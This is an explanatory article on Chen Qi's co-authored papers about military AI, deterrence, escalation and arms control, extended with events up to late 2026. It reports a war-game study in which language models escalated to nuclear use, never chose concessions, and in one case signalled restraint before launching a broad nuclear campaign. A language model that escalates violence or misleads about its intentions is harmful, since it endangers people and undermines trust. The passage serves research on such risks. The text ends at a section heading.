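# Chen Qi on artificial intelligence and international security

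## Who is Chen Qi, and what has he written about AI?

Chen Qi (陈琪) is a Chinese scholar of international relations and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He mainly studies relations between China and the United States. Since 2020 he has also co-written a few papers on whether military artificial intelligence sets off arms races, makes leaders misread one another in a crisis, or weakens nuclear deterrence, and on what limits governments might agree to put on it.

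The two texts that matter most are a 2020 essay and a 2023 survey article. Chen wrote the four-page essay, "Why worry about AI's impact on international security" (为何担心人工智能冲击国际安全), with Zhu Rongsheng, a younger Tsinghua researcher, for the magazine *People's Tribune*. *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) surveys what strategists, arms control scholars and campaigners had argued up to then. Chen is the third of its four authors. Much of the article reports other people's positions, so Chen and his co-authors may be describing a claim without endorsing it.

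### Career

Chen came to AI late, from international relations. Tsinghua University's *Chen Qi* profile lists his studies in international politics at Peking University from 1987 to 1991, a master's degree from Renmin University of China in 1996, and a doctorate from Tsinghua's Institute of International Studies in 2002. He was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001 and at the University of Illinois in 2005. A second profile, Tsinghua University's *CHEN Qi*, from the university's Institute for AI International Governance, describes him as a tenured professor and director of the Center for US-China Relations. It lists China-US relations, international organisations and global governance as his research fields, but not AI.

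Chen is connected to the AI debate through the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank that Tsinghua set up on November 7, 2018. CISS's *CHEN Qi* profile lists him as its deputy director. According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the centre has studied AI's effect on national security and international relations since its first year. Until June 2020, Chen was also a resident scholar at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. He ran that centre's US-China "Track II" dialogue, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Chen Qi* page. Track II talks are held between scholars and former officials outside government channels. The ones Chen ran covered US-China relations and East Asian affairs in general, and are separate from the dialogue on AI that CISS has held with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

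Tsinghua's list of his publications stops in 2017, and none of the titles on it concerns AI. He wrote a book on how Chinese states intervened in one another's affairs in the Spring and Autumn period, roughly the eighth to the fifth centuries BC. He also published articles on the norms of international intervention, naval building by rising powers, and leadership in the design of international institutions. An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is in a treaty. Norms are also half the subject of the 2023 paper, but that alone does not show that Chen wrote the part about them.

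The name is common, and its romanized form can stand for several different Chinese names, so a search for "Chen Qi" and "artificial intelligence" brings up unrelated people. The Chinese characters identify him. Tsinghua University lists a 陈琪 among the professors in its Department of International Relations, with the same three fields, and the 2023 paper lists a 陈琪 at CISS. He is a different person from Chen Jin, the fourth author of the 2023 paper, who works at Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management.

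### The writings on AI, and who wrote them

The earliest text that might be Chen's is listed without an author on the CISS website. The centre posted CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020) on February 21, 2020, as number 8 in a series of English reports. Apart from the first word, its subtitle, "Why Are We Concerned about the Impact of AI on International Security?", is nearly the same as the title of the *People's Tribune* essay. The essay also appeared in an issue numbered 8, but this is a coincidence, since the think tank's reports and the magazine are numbered separately.

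Some evidence suggests that the report is an English version of the essay. The day before, CISS had posted number 1 in the same series, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), also without naming an author. Its title closely matches that of a 2019 Chinese article by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, which the 2023 paper cites. If number 1 is a translation of Fu's article, number 8 could well be a translation of Chen and Zhu's essay. But matching titles are weak evidence, because the centre might equally have given one title to two pieces by different staff, or revised the text heavily between languages. Chen is probably an author of the English report, but this is unproven, so it is safer to cite the report as the centre's and the essay as Chen and Zhu's.

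The essay is short and appeared in a magazine for general readers interested in politics. Zhu, Chen and their co-authors cite it only once in the 2023 paper, for a point about how a state might protect its nuclear forces from an enemy that can find them more easily.

A third joint text is more technical. Zhu, Chen Jiashu, Feng Ziwen and Chen Qi, listed in that order, published it in *Computer Engineering and Applications* in August 2022. It covers how much AI adds to military target recognition and what legal risks follow. Zhu and Su (2023) cite the paper in a report on AI governance, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Developments and new trends in the global governance of AI security"), when explaining why small states are at a disadvantage. Target recognition needs large amounts of good reconnaissance data. Great powers can collect more of it, so they can build better systems, and they also learn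 more about how such systems fail.

The *Forum on Science and Technology in China* received the 2023 paper on April 29, 2022, and published it in March 2023. The authors updated it in between, since they mention meetings held up to August 2022. They say their aim is to sort through the existing views on governance and the assumptions behind them, not to offer a theory of how norms arise. They group the views on danger into four camps: that AI stimulates arms races, that it undermines stability in a crisis, that it deepens the rivalry between great powers, and that the whole risk is overestimated. They attribute most of what follows to others, with phrases such as "some hold that" or "one study argues".

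In places, the authors give their own views. They conclude that no single approach to governance will dominate in the short term, call for more empirical research, and criticise the United States for adding AI to aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much of this is Chen's. Zhu is the first author and the only one with a biographical note in the journal, which lists him as a postdoctoral researcher, born in 1991, who works on AI and international security. A grant from China's National Social Science Fund paid for both the paper and his 2023 report with Su Shi.

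The wording also supports this. In December 2021, more than four months before the joint paper went to the journal, CISS published a report by Zhu alone, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarising AI and how China and the United States might respond together") (Zhu 2021). It contains, almost word for word, the criticism of the American aircraft and a line about the United States defeating itself by winning technological leadership while sacrificing its own security. Chen put his name to these sentences as a co-author in 2023, so it is fair to hold him to them, but it would be wrong to present them as his thinking in particular.

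Zhu wrote the 2021 report alone and the 2023 report with Su, then an undergraduate at Chang'an University. Both reports overlap with the joint papers in subject and sources, so they help explain what the joint papers mean, but they are not evidence of what Chen thinks.

No paper, interview or speech by Chen on AI from April 2023 to 2026 is easy to find. He was still working in international relations in April 2024, when his department at Tsinghua University was advertising postdoctoral posts in his research group. CISS has published steadily on AI since then, but the work is by other people. Its March 2026 report on terrorists and criminals misusing AI, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security") by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), has six authors, and Chen is not one of them. He may have written something that is harder to find,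 particularly in Chinese journals, since Tsinghua's list of his work ends before his first paper on AI.

### The AI these papers have in mind

All of this work predates today's AI agents, as the first sentence of the English report shows. It states that scientists generally place AI at the stage of "weak AI" or "ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence), able only to fulfil "a certain task" or address "a specific issue". One example, from the 2023 paper's references, is a neural network that researchers trained in 2017 to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in aerial and satellite images. Such a program may search faster than any human analyst, but it cannot do anything else, such as plan an attack on the sites it finds.

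The most advanced form of AI on the scale is artificial superintelligence. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, defined it as future AI that far surpasses the human brain in computing and thinking. Zhu, Chen and their colleagues mention this possibility once, when they report an older argument that armed forces must never use weapons that can evolve and copy themselves.

The systems that now get most of the attention fall between these two ends. They are general-purpose language models, and agents built on them that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. The 2023 paper doesn't discuss them. It was finished before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and Zhu discussed ChatGPT only in his separate report in March 2023. By January 2026 CISS was publishing on what losing control of an AI system would mean, a question that hardly arises for a program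 that finds missile sites.

The 2023 paper also calls AI an enabling technology, one that has military effect only when armies combine it with missiles, robots or networks. The power of nuclear weapons, by contrast, was clear from their first use. On this account, AI changes what other weapons can do, so its effect on relations between states depends on which weapons it is combined with, who has them, and what the other side believes about them.

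### Four terms from strategic studies

The papers take for granted a vocabulary that dates from the Cold War.

A **security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they arm in turn. In a 2021 report, Zhu draws the idea from the political scientists John Herz, Robert Jervis and Tang Shiping, and adds that the dilemma is worst where trust is low, channels of communication are few and the weapons are good for attack. Suppose a country stations armed drones along its border to stop raids. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the drones would also strike its barracks, so it buys drones of its own. The first country takes the purchase as proof of hostile intent and orders more. Both countries have spent money and are less safe, though neither wanted a war. An arms race can also start because one side wants to dominate, but the security dilemma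 is more troubling because it can occur without an aggressor.

**Strategic stability** is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. The standard example is two nuclear powers that each keep missile submarines at sea where the other cannot find them. Neither can disarm the other by surprise or gain much from building more. Ding and Jiang (2025) treat the two parts of this definition separately, as crisis stability and arms-race stability, in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability").

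**Crisis stability** concerns the pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun. If two states keep all their bombers parked in the open on a few airfields, this may do no harm in quiet years. But when a border clash breaks out, each air force knows that whoever attacks first will destroy the other's planes on the ground, so waiting becomes dangerous even for a government that wants peace. If both had kept their bombers in hardened shelters, they would have time to talk.

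A **second strike** is a nuclear retaliation carried out with the weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. If a state has 100 missiles, for example, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them, the prospect of the remaining ten hitting its cities should deter any rival. But if the rival's surveillance improves until an attack would destroy 99, the state can count on only one missile to retaliate with, and missile defences might stop it. In a crisis, its leaders would then have a reason to fire early, before they lose the ability to retaliate. They would have the same reason if they wrongly believed that the rival's surveillance had improved.

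## How could military AI lead states to miscalculate and escalate?

The military effect of AI is harder to judge than that of the first atomic bombs. Zhu and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether it will produce a military revolution, or how long one would take. AI has both civilian and military uses, so it spreads easily, and a state that spends heavily to gain a lead may soon lose it. Rivals cannot tell how much military advantage that state has gained.

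Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how good a missile's software is. Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, makes a similar point in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Analysts can count ships, tanks and warheads and understand their physics, but experts still dispute whether anyone can measure AI models accurately. Much of the danger therefore comes from what states believe about one another's AI. Some Chinese scholars disagree with this picture. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), reject simple comparisons with nuclear technology. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), hold that AI does not disturb nuclear deterrence.

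### Racing for better weapons

Zhu and colleagues, citing the political scientist James Johnson, expect AI rivals to compete for technological leadership, whereas nuclear rivals competed over the number of warheads. Being behind then feels more dangerous. Singer points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700, but he doubts that any government would accept having 16% of its opponent's AI capability.

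The 2023 paper uses the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began on September 27, 2020, as an example of a weapon that other states rush to copy. When its ground attack stalled, Azerbaijan gained the upper hand with armed TB-2 drones, Harop drones that destroy themselves on their targets, and converted An-2 aircraft. Zhu and colleagues report the view that this success would lead more countries to buy armed drones. That prediction is plausible, but the case is weak evidence about AI because human operators flew the TB-2s remotely. It supports the narrower claim that a visible victory creates demand for whatever weapon seems to have won it.

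Demand for military AI becomes dangerous when states field systems without enough testing. Many AI systems are easy to attack, or fail in conditions unlike those they were trained for. The authors grant that caution about these flaws could slow a race, but they think the pursuit of power will prevail and some states will loosen their safety rules until they accept substandard or untested weapons. They cite Scharre (2019), who argues in *Killer Apps* that falling behind is less dangerous for each country than the belief that it is in a race, because that belief pushes everyone to field unsafe systems. If he is right, this can happen even when there is no race.

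Zhu and colleagues see the same pattern between the two largest AI powers. They report the argument that the United States treats Chinese progress in AI as a threat, while China concludes that it must move faster to counter American restrictions. Their discussion of misperception covers only America's misreading of China, though the theory of the security dilemma gives no reason to expect Chinese leaders to read American intentions any better.

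### Bad data, strange advice and misplaced trust

An arms race may take years to make a war more likely. The paper next describes four things that can go wrong if leaders rely on AI during a crisis, when they have to judge what an opponent is doing.

The first is bias. People choose the examples a system learns from and can build their own assumptions into it without noticing. A program trained on data from one war may also produce errors in a later one. Singer gives the example of data from the counterinsurgency campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, which is a poor guide to today's conflicts.

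An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. Zhu and colleagues describe a state whose poisoned system feeds it false reconnaissance and leads its forces into a trap. Data poisoning doesn't always require breaking into a computer. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, note that an adversary can set a false precedent through its own behaviour. Suppose a country sends its missile units into the field every spring and always brings them home. A system trained on those years may classify the movement as an exercise even when it isn't one.

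Third, good advice from a machine may still make a crisis worse. A program can recommend a move that no human planner would have thought of, which may surprise the opponent and win. But the opponent then has to work out whether the move is a feint, a blunder or the start of an attack, and the safest response to all three is to prepare for the worst.

Finally, leaders may trust AI too much. The authors argue that if leaders believe it always works, they will show off their forces without fear of the consequences, and the crisis will keep escalating. Geist and Lohn suggest that such trust might come from using everyday software. People who let it plan their routes and answer their emails get used to its being right, although those tasks have little in common with nuclear war. Some participants in RAND's workshops were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence nuclear decisions,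 while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with the idea, and the split seemed generational.

The 2023 paper misdates the RAND study to May 2017 in its text but correctly gives 2018 in its references. RAND held the workshops behind the study in May and June 2017, but the study carries a 2018 copyright, and RAND's announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), is dated April 24, 2018.

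### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

The paper's most serious argument, which Zhu and colleagues take from RAND, is that AI could help a state find, track, target and hit the weapons its rival keeps for a retaliatory second strike. A country that depends on those weapons would then be under pressure to fire first in a crisis.

In a hypothetical example that is not Chen's, a state has 20 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 10 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is about one in a million (0.5^20). If better tracking raises the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher to 95%, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to about 36% (0.95^20). Most of that increase comes between 90% and 95%, since at 90% the chance that none survives is still only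 about 12%.

The attacker would still be taking a huge risk, with a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives, but the defender has to plan for the 36% chance of losing them all. These figures assume that the chance of finding each launcher is independent of the others. If one tracking system instead has a 95% chance of finding all 20 launchers and a 5% chance of finding none, the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of losing them all rises to 95%.

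Reaching such probabilities would be difficult. Mobile launchers can move while a warhead is in flight, so the attacker has to cover an area around their last known position. Geist and Lohn calculated that, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering a single launcher would take three of the 475-kiloton warheads carried by American Trident missiles, or five of the 100-kiloton ones. At three per launcher, an attacker would need 60 of the larger warheads against the state in the example. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough for each launcher, but the defender would probably notice the attacker stationing them there.

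However, Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look capable to the defender to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that already does. The risk here comes from a rival overestimating the system, whereas with machine advisers it comes from a state trusting its own adviser too much.

What could the threatened state do, short of firing first? The 2023 paper cites Chen and Zhu's 2020 essay for three answers:

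- It could attack the sensors that are looking for its weapons.
- It could use generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes by trying to fool a second program that learns to spot them. The resulting fakes might mislead the enemy's image recognition.
- It could rely on strategic deception more generally, for example with decoys or false movements.

The first two had already come up in RAND's workshops. All three might save some launchers, since an attacker who cannot trust his information about the targets has less reason to strike. But Zhu and colleagues, citing the arms control scholars Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, add that these measures also make the state's behaviour harder to predict. A government that blinds a satellite to protect its missiles is doing what it would also do before launching them. Fakes may also lead a rival who knows that some of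 what he sees is false to stop believing evidence that no attack is coming.

### Reasons to expect less danger

Zhu and colleagues also report the opposing argument that better intelligence could make deterrence more stable, because leaders would have to guess less. On this view, threats and promises would become more believable, and the risk of war would fall in a virtuous cycle.

This argument also comes from the RAND study, but the 2023 paper leaves out its conditions. Geist and Lohn wrote that all sides would need equally good intelligence and genuinely benign intentions, and that officials' confidence in the system would have to be justified. Without equally good intelligence, the weaker state would feel more exposed than before. The 2023 paper itself describes the United States and China as competing for technological leadership, which gives little reason to expect their intelligence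 to be equally good.

A second stabilising argument in the paper is less convincing. The authors write that AI can help to locate missile silos, so a threatened state could strengthen its silos and keep its second-strike capability. But better ways of locating silos help the attacker first. The source they cite is the 2017 work on finding Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, which are air defences, not nuclear missile silos.

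Others think that armed forces will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to matter soon. Commanders may not trust the systems. Units would need training and might adopt the systems at different speeds, which could make them less effective together. According to the 2023 paper, applying to deploy a system in the United States takes two weeks. The applicant then spends six months sharing data to win approval, another six months to a year persuading other departments to let the system run on their platforms, and several more months on software updates. Military culture adds to the delay. A member of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by analysing drone video, said that military organisations resisted the technology because it was disruptive and its benefits took time to appear.

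Zhu and colleagues consider American statements of caution about military AI weak signals, because the statements leave out the aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. In September 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A Pentagon advisory board called for rigorous testing soon afterwards. But Zhu and colleagues write that the US Air Force had already put AI on the F-35 fighter and the B-2 bomber to improve targeting and coordination with drones.

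This is a fair point about reassurance, since a promise about who gives the order does not limit what the aircraft can find and hit. The evidence is thin, though. The authors describe the upgrade as complete, but they cite only a December 2019 magazine article with a title about how AI "is going to make" the two aircraft stronger. AI that helps a pilot find a target is also very different from AI that decides on a nuclear strike. The two governments went on to discuss promises about that decision, and the 2023 paper proposes such a promise.

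The authors concluded that neither side of the dispute was likely to concede, because most of the arguments came from security theory and there was little empirical research. By the end of 2026, more evidence was available.

### What happened when language models fought nuclear crises

The best-known experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

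On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose move was replaced knew about it.

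In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, and 76% of games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. A model chose it deliberately once, in a game Gemini was playing, and accidents caused the other two.

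Press coverage did not report these figures clearly. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, and Payne's paper gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that tactical weapons were used in about 75% of games. That is close to the average of the three models' separate rates, which may explain the difference.

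In one game, misreading and accident both contributed to escalation. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 signalled more force than it used. On the next turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned that into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one.

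The experiment supports the idea that machine behaviour can make intentions harder to read, and that a record of restraint can mislead an opponent. It provides less evidence about the rest of the 2023 paper's argument. No human leader took part, so it couldn't test whether people trust machines too much, and no human players went through the same crises for comparison. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the other details. The models were also playing assigned characters, including a risk-taking leader, and newer models have since replaced all three.

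Singer objects that the attention given to such studies is misplaced, because no government is likely to hand a nuclear decision to a machine. There are no data from real nuclear wars to train one on, and opponents could manipulate its inputs. American law calls for a human in nuclear decisions. He also thinks political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. He reports that none of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI-related work concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a secret nuclear project would be unlikely to appear in a public tender. Still, Payne agrees with Singer's main point, writing that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

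Singer does take arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed seriously. The first two are also the main dangers in the 2023 paper, which he doesn't mention. He is more specific about machine speed. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming nuclear strike and decide how to respond. Gliding hypersonic weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes. Humans would still make the decision, but they would have much less time to discover a mistake.

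### Maven and the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is a harder test because it was real, and it counts heavily against the argument from slow adoption. Approval procedures may still delay individual systems, but they did not keep AI out of a major war. Staff on the Maven programme had complained of military resistance, and Google left it in 2018, but by the time of the war it had become a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Singer puts the American total for the first four weeks at more than 10,000.

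Singer writes that the fighting also included a non-nuclear version of the hunt for mobile launchers. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them. This fits RAND's finding that an attacker needs weapons close to the target. It doesn't show that a nuclear power's launchers are now vulnerable, since Russia or China would have far stronger defenses against such drones. The number of launchers that escaped matters most for deterrence, but Singer doesn't give it.

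One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek says press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

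If the reports are right, Minab involved two of the dangers described in the 2023 paper, bad data and misplaced trust. But outdated intelligence led to bombing errors long before AI, and human analysts working from the same files might have chosen the same building. Investigators need to determine whether Maven's speed, or the officers' faith in the system, removed a check that would have caught the mistake. Whatever they find, the error happened after the war had begun, and Singer finds no link between AI and the decision to start it.

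## What limits on military AI do the papers consider workable?

The 2023 paper groups proposals for limiting military AI by who would impose the limits. Great powers could hold back or sign arms control agreements. Non-governmental groups could win a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The researchers and companies that build the technology could refuse some kinds of work. Zhu and colleagues see some use in each approach and expect none to dominate soon. They suggest narrower measures of their own, including rules for particular battlefield situations and a promise between China and the United States about nuclear command.

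### Restraint among the great powers

A state can limit its own military AI unilaterally. The paper reports that Greg Allen, an American policy researcher, compared AI with biological weapons because both draw on technology that civilians also use. The United States lost little when it gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, because its nuclear forces could already deter a biological attack. Allen wanted the same self-restraint written into American policy on military AI. The main weakness of the comparison is that a state that gave up military AI would have no substitute for it, since nuclear weapons cannot help an air force find tanks.

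Others favor agreements between rivals. The diplomat Amandeep Gill notes that Washington and Moscow needed many years to build channels of communication, common rules and habits of restraint, and he expects similar arrangements for AI to take as long. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer want the great powers to agree on minimum limits quickly. They think governments could at the same time pursue a treaty restricting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, and a deal among the main powers about one type of weapon.

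Zhu and colleagues agree that the leading AI powers should set limits quickly, while they still can, because an arms race has already begun in some areas. They also warn that making AI weapons safer and more reliable will make leaders more willing to use them, which could speed up the race. On this view, testing can prevent accidents without reducing the number of weapons.

The paper's most specific arms control proposal is to favour defensive autonomous weapons, which would deter attacks by raising their cost. Because uncrewed weapons are cheaper than traditional large ones, leaders could also cut their military budgets and encourage other states to do the same. The authors accept that no weapon is purely defensive, but they suggest that a defensive weapon should have a short range, carry few munitions and lack the advanced autonomy that an offensive one needs. They expect states to agree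 more easily to ban long-range weapons with sophisticated AI, because these are expensive. The authors appear to recommend this approach, but they cite a 2009 article by Armin Krishnan and may only be reporting his argument.

Inspectors could check range and munitions by looking at the hardware, but autonomy depends largely on software, which an army could replace soon after the inspection. Short range also doesn't guarantee that a weapon is defensive, since a drone that flies only 20 kilometres can still attack an airfield if someone launches it from a truck nearby. Low prices might lead governments to buy more weapons instead of spending less. The proposal would ease the security dilemma only if neighbours could see that the weapons were defensive, and they could see every feature except the AI.

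### Why a ban may not follow the landmine treaty

Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on October 19, 2012. By the paper's count, it grew to 151 groups from 63 countries. Some of its leaders had campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs, and they hoped to use the same method of persuading the public that a weapon is wrong so that public pressure would push governments towards a treaty.

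Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that campaigners can repeat their success against landmines with autonomous weapons. Everyone can recognise a landmine, but states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so campaigners cannot tell governments exactly what to give up. Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies than mines, which makes governments more reluctant to lose them. Finally, landmines had killed and maimed large numbers of people, and photographs of the victims moved the public. Campaigners had no comparable evidence of a humanitarian disaster caused by autonomous weapons.

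The lack of victims may matter less than the paper suggests. In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons, another of the campaign's precedents, before armies had used them widely. But those lasers were easy to define and had limited military value, so the example strengthens the paper's other two reasons.

China's official position shows how much depends on the definition. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) sets out the five characteristics by which the Chinese government identifies an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

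- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns and expands its own functions in ways that go beyond what humans predicted.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing, because adding an off switch to a weapon would be enough to exempt it. Few commanders would want a weapon that cannot tell targets apart anyway, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China would allow other autonomous weapons under regulation, provided humans keep control and can intervene at any time.

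Even with a definition, governments could still resist limits. Zhu and colleagues note that a state could argue that better technology will make autonomous weapons more obedient to the law, or could deploy them in the deep sea, far from civilians. It could also publish ethical principles and promise restraint to soften criticism. They see such moves as part of the great powers' contest over who writes the rules.

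They also warn that a hasty blanket ban would hold back civilian AI and the economic growth it brings, but they do not explain how. A treaty could ban certain weapons without restricting the underlying software, much as the ban on chemical weapons allows a civilian chemical industry. The concern would apply more strongly to a treaty that restricted the research itself.

By the end of 2026 the campaign had still not won its treaty. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement that 128 countries have ratified. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Governments did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin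 in 2026.

The choice of verb was deliberate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2:00 on the last morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and in ABC News' report, too, the sources who blame Russia most are advocacy groups. ABC News itself says only that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop such weapons.

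The outcome fits the paper's prediction that states would resist this ban more than the one on mines. It also points to an obstacle the paper's comparison leaves out, the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one country block an agreement. Supporters of the landmine ban avoided this by negotiating their 1997 treaty outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to look outside the convention too. A treaty reached that way might stigmatise the weapons, but the countries with the most advanced military AI could stay out.

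### Can the people who build AI refuse?

Engineers have some power over military AI because armies need their work. Zhu and colleagues argue that researchers increasingly believe AI should benefit humanity, and that this belief slows weapons development. Their main example is Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was helping Project Maven analyse drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking it to withdraw, and in June Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, announced that Google would not renew its contract.

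The authors expect such unity to break down because nationalism and money will draw some engineers into military projects. They quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as arguing that the country will be in trouble if its big technology companies turn the Pentagon away. But they think an army that depends on private companies has to justify itself to those companies, and they cite as evidence the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. They describe the two sides as influencing each other and compromising, with neither subordinate to the other.

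Later events support the more pessimistic part of this view. Maven continued without Google into the Iran war. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic then showed that the government can punish a supplier for setting conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that treats its products as a danger to the military. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026.

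The courts have disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California ruled in August against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

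Anthropic's case is harder for the paper than Google's exit. Google declined further work, whereas Anthropic was willing to supply the military but wanted two limits on how the military used its product. That is close to the compromise the authors had in mind. If the appeals ruling stands, other companies will have reason to hesitate before asking for similar terms.

### Rules for particular situations

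The authors expect no single approach to prevail because these groups overlap. Campaigners and arms control experts both fear that AI weapons will upset strategic stability, so they can sometimes work together. Some engineers join national weapons programmes while others help the campaigners. The limits governments finally accept will depend on how strong moral pressure is relative to the pursuit of power. The forecast is cautious, and events up to the end of 2026 have borne it out.

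In the meantime, Zhu and colleagues recommend that governments start from realistic situations in which armies would use AI weapons and negotiate agreements about them. For example, troops might be stationed near a dam. The laws of war protect dams and hydroelectric plants when an attack could cause severe harm to civilians. An AI weapon might aim only at the troops and still destroy the dam, flooding the people who live below it.

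Governments could agree on such a rule without first defining autonomous weapons. For example, they could require a human to approve any strike within a certain distance of a large dam. Investigators could also see that a dam had collapsed, although they might struggle to prove who or what had approved the strike. But negotiators cannot foresee every dangerous situation, and protecting dams would do nothing to slow an arms race.

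The preference for rules that vary by situation is close to Chinese government policy. In a working paper submitted to the UN talks in August 2022 and quoted by CISS, China called for regulating weapons according to the scenario and their degree of autonomy. It warned that general bans could weaken legitimate defence and the peaceful use of technology. The scholars had sent their article to the journal in April but revised it later, so it is unclear from the dates whether either text influenced the other.

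Deception is harder to regulate. Zhu and colleagues ask how anyone would verify a ban on secretly attacking an enemy's sensors, poisoning its data or labelling military sites as civilian ones, but they have no answer. Such a ban could make war safer for civilians, but it could also rule out measures that Chen and Zhu's 2020 essay suggested for protecting nuclear forces, leaving a weaker nuclear power more exposed.

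### The promise about nuclear command

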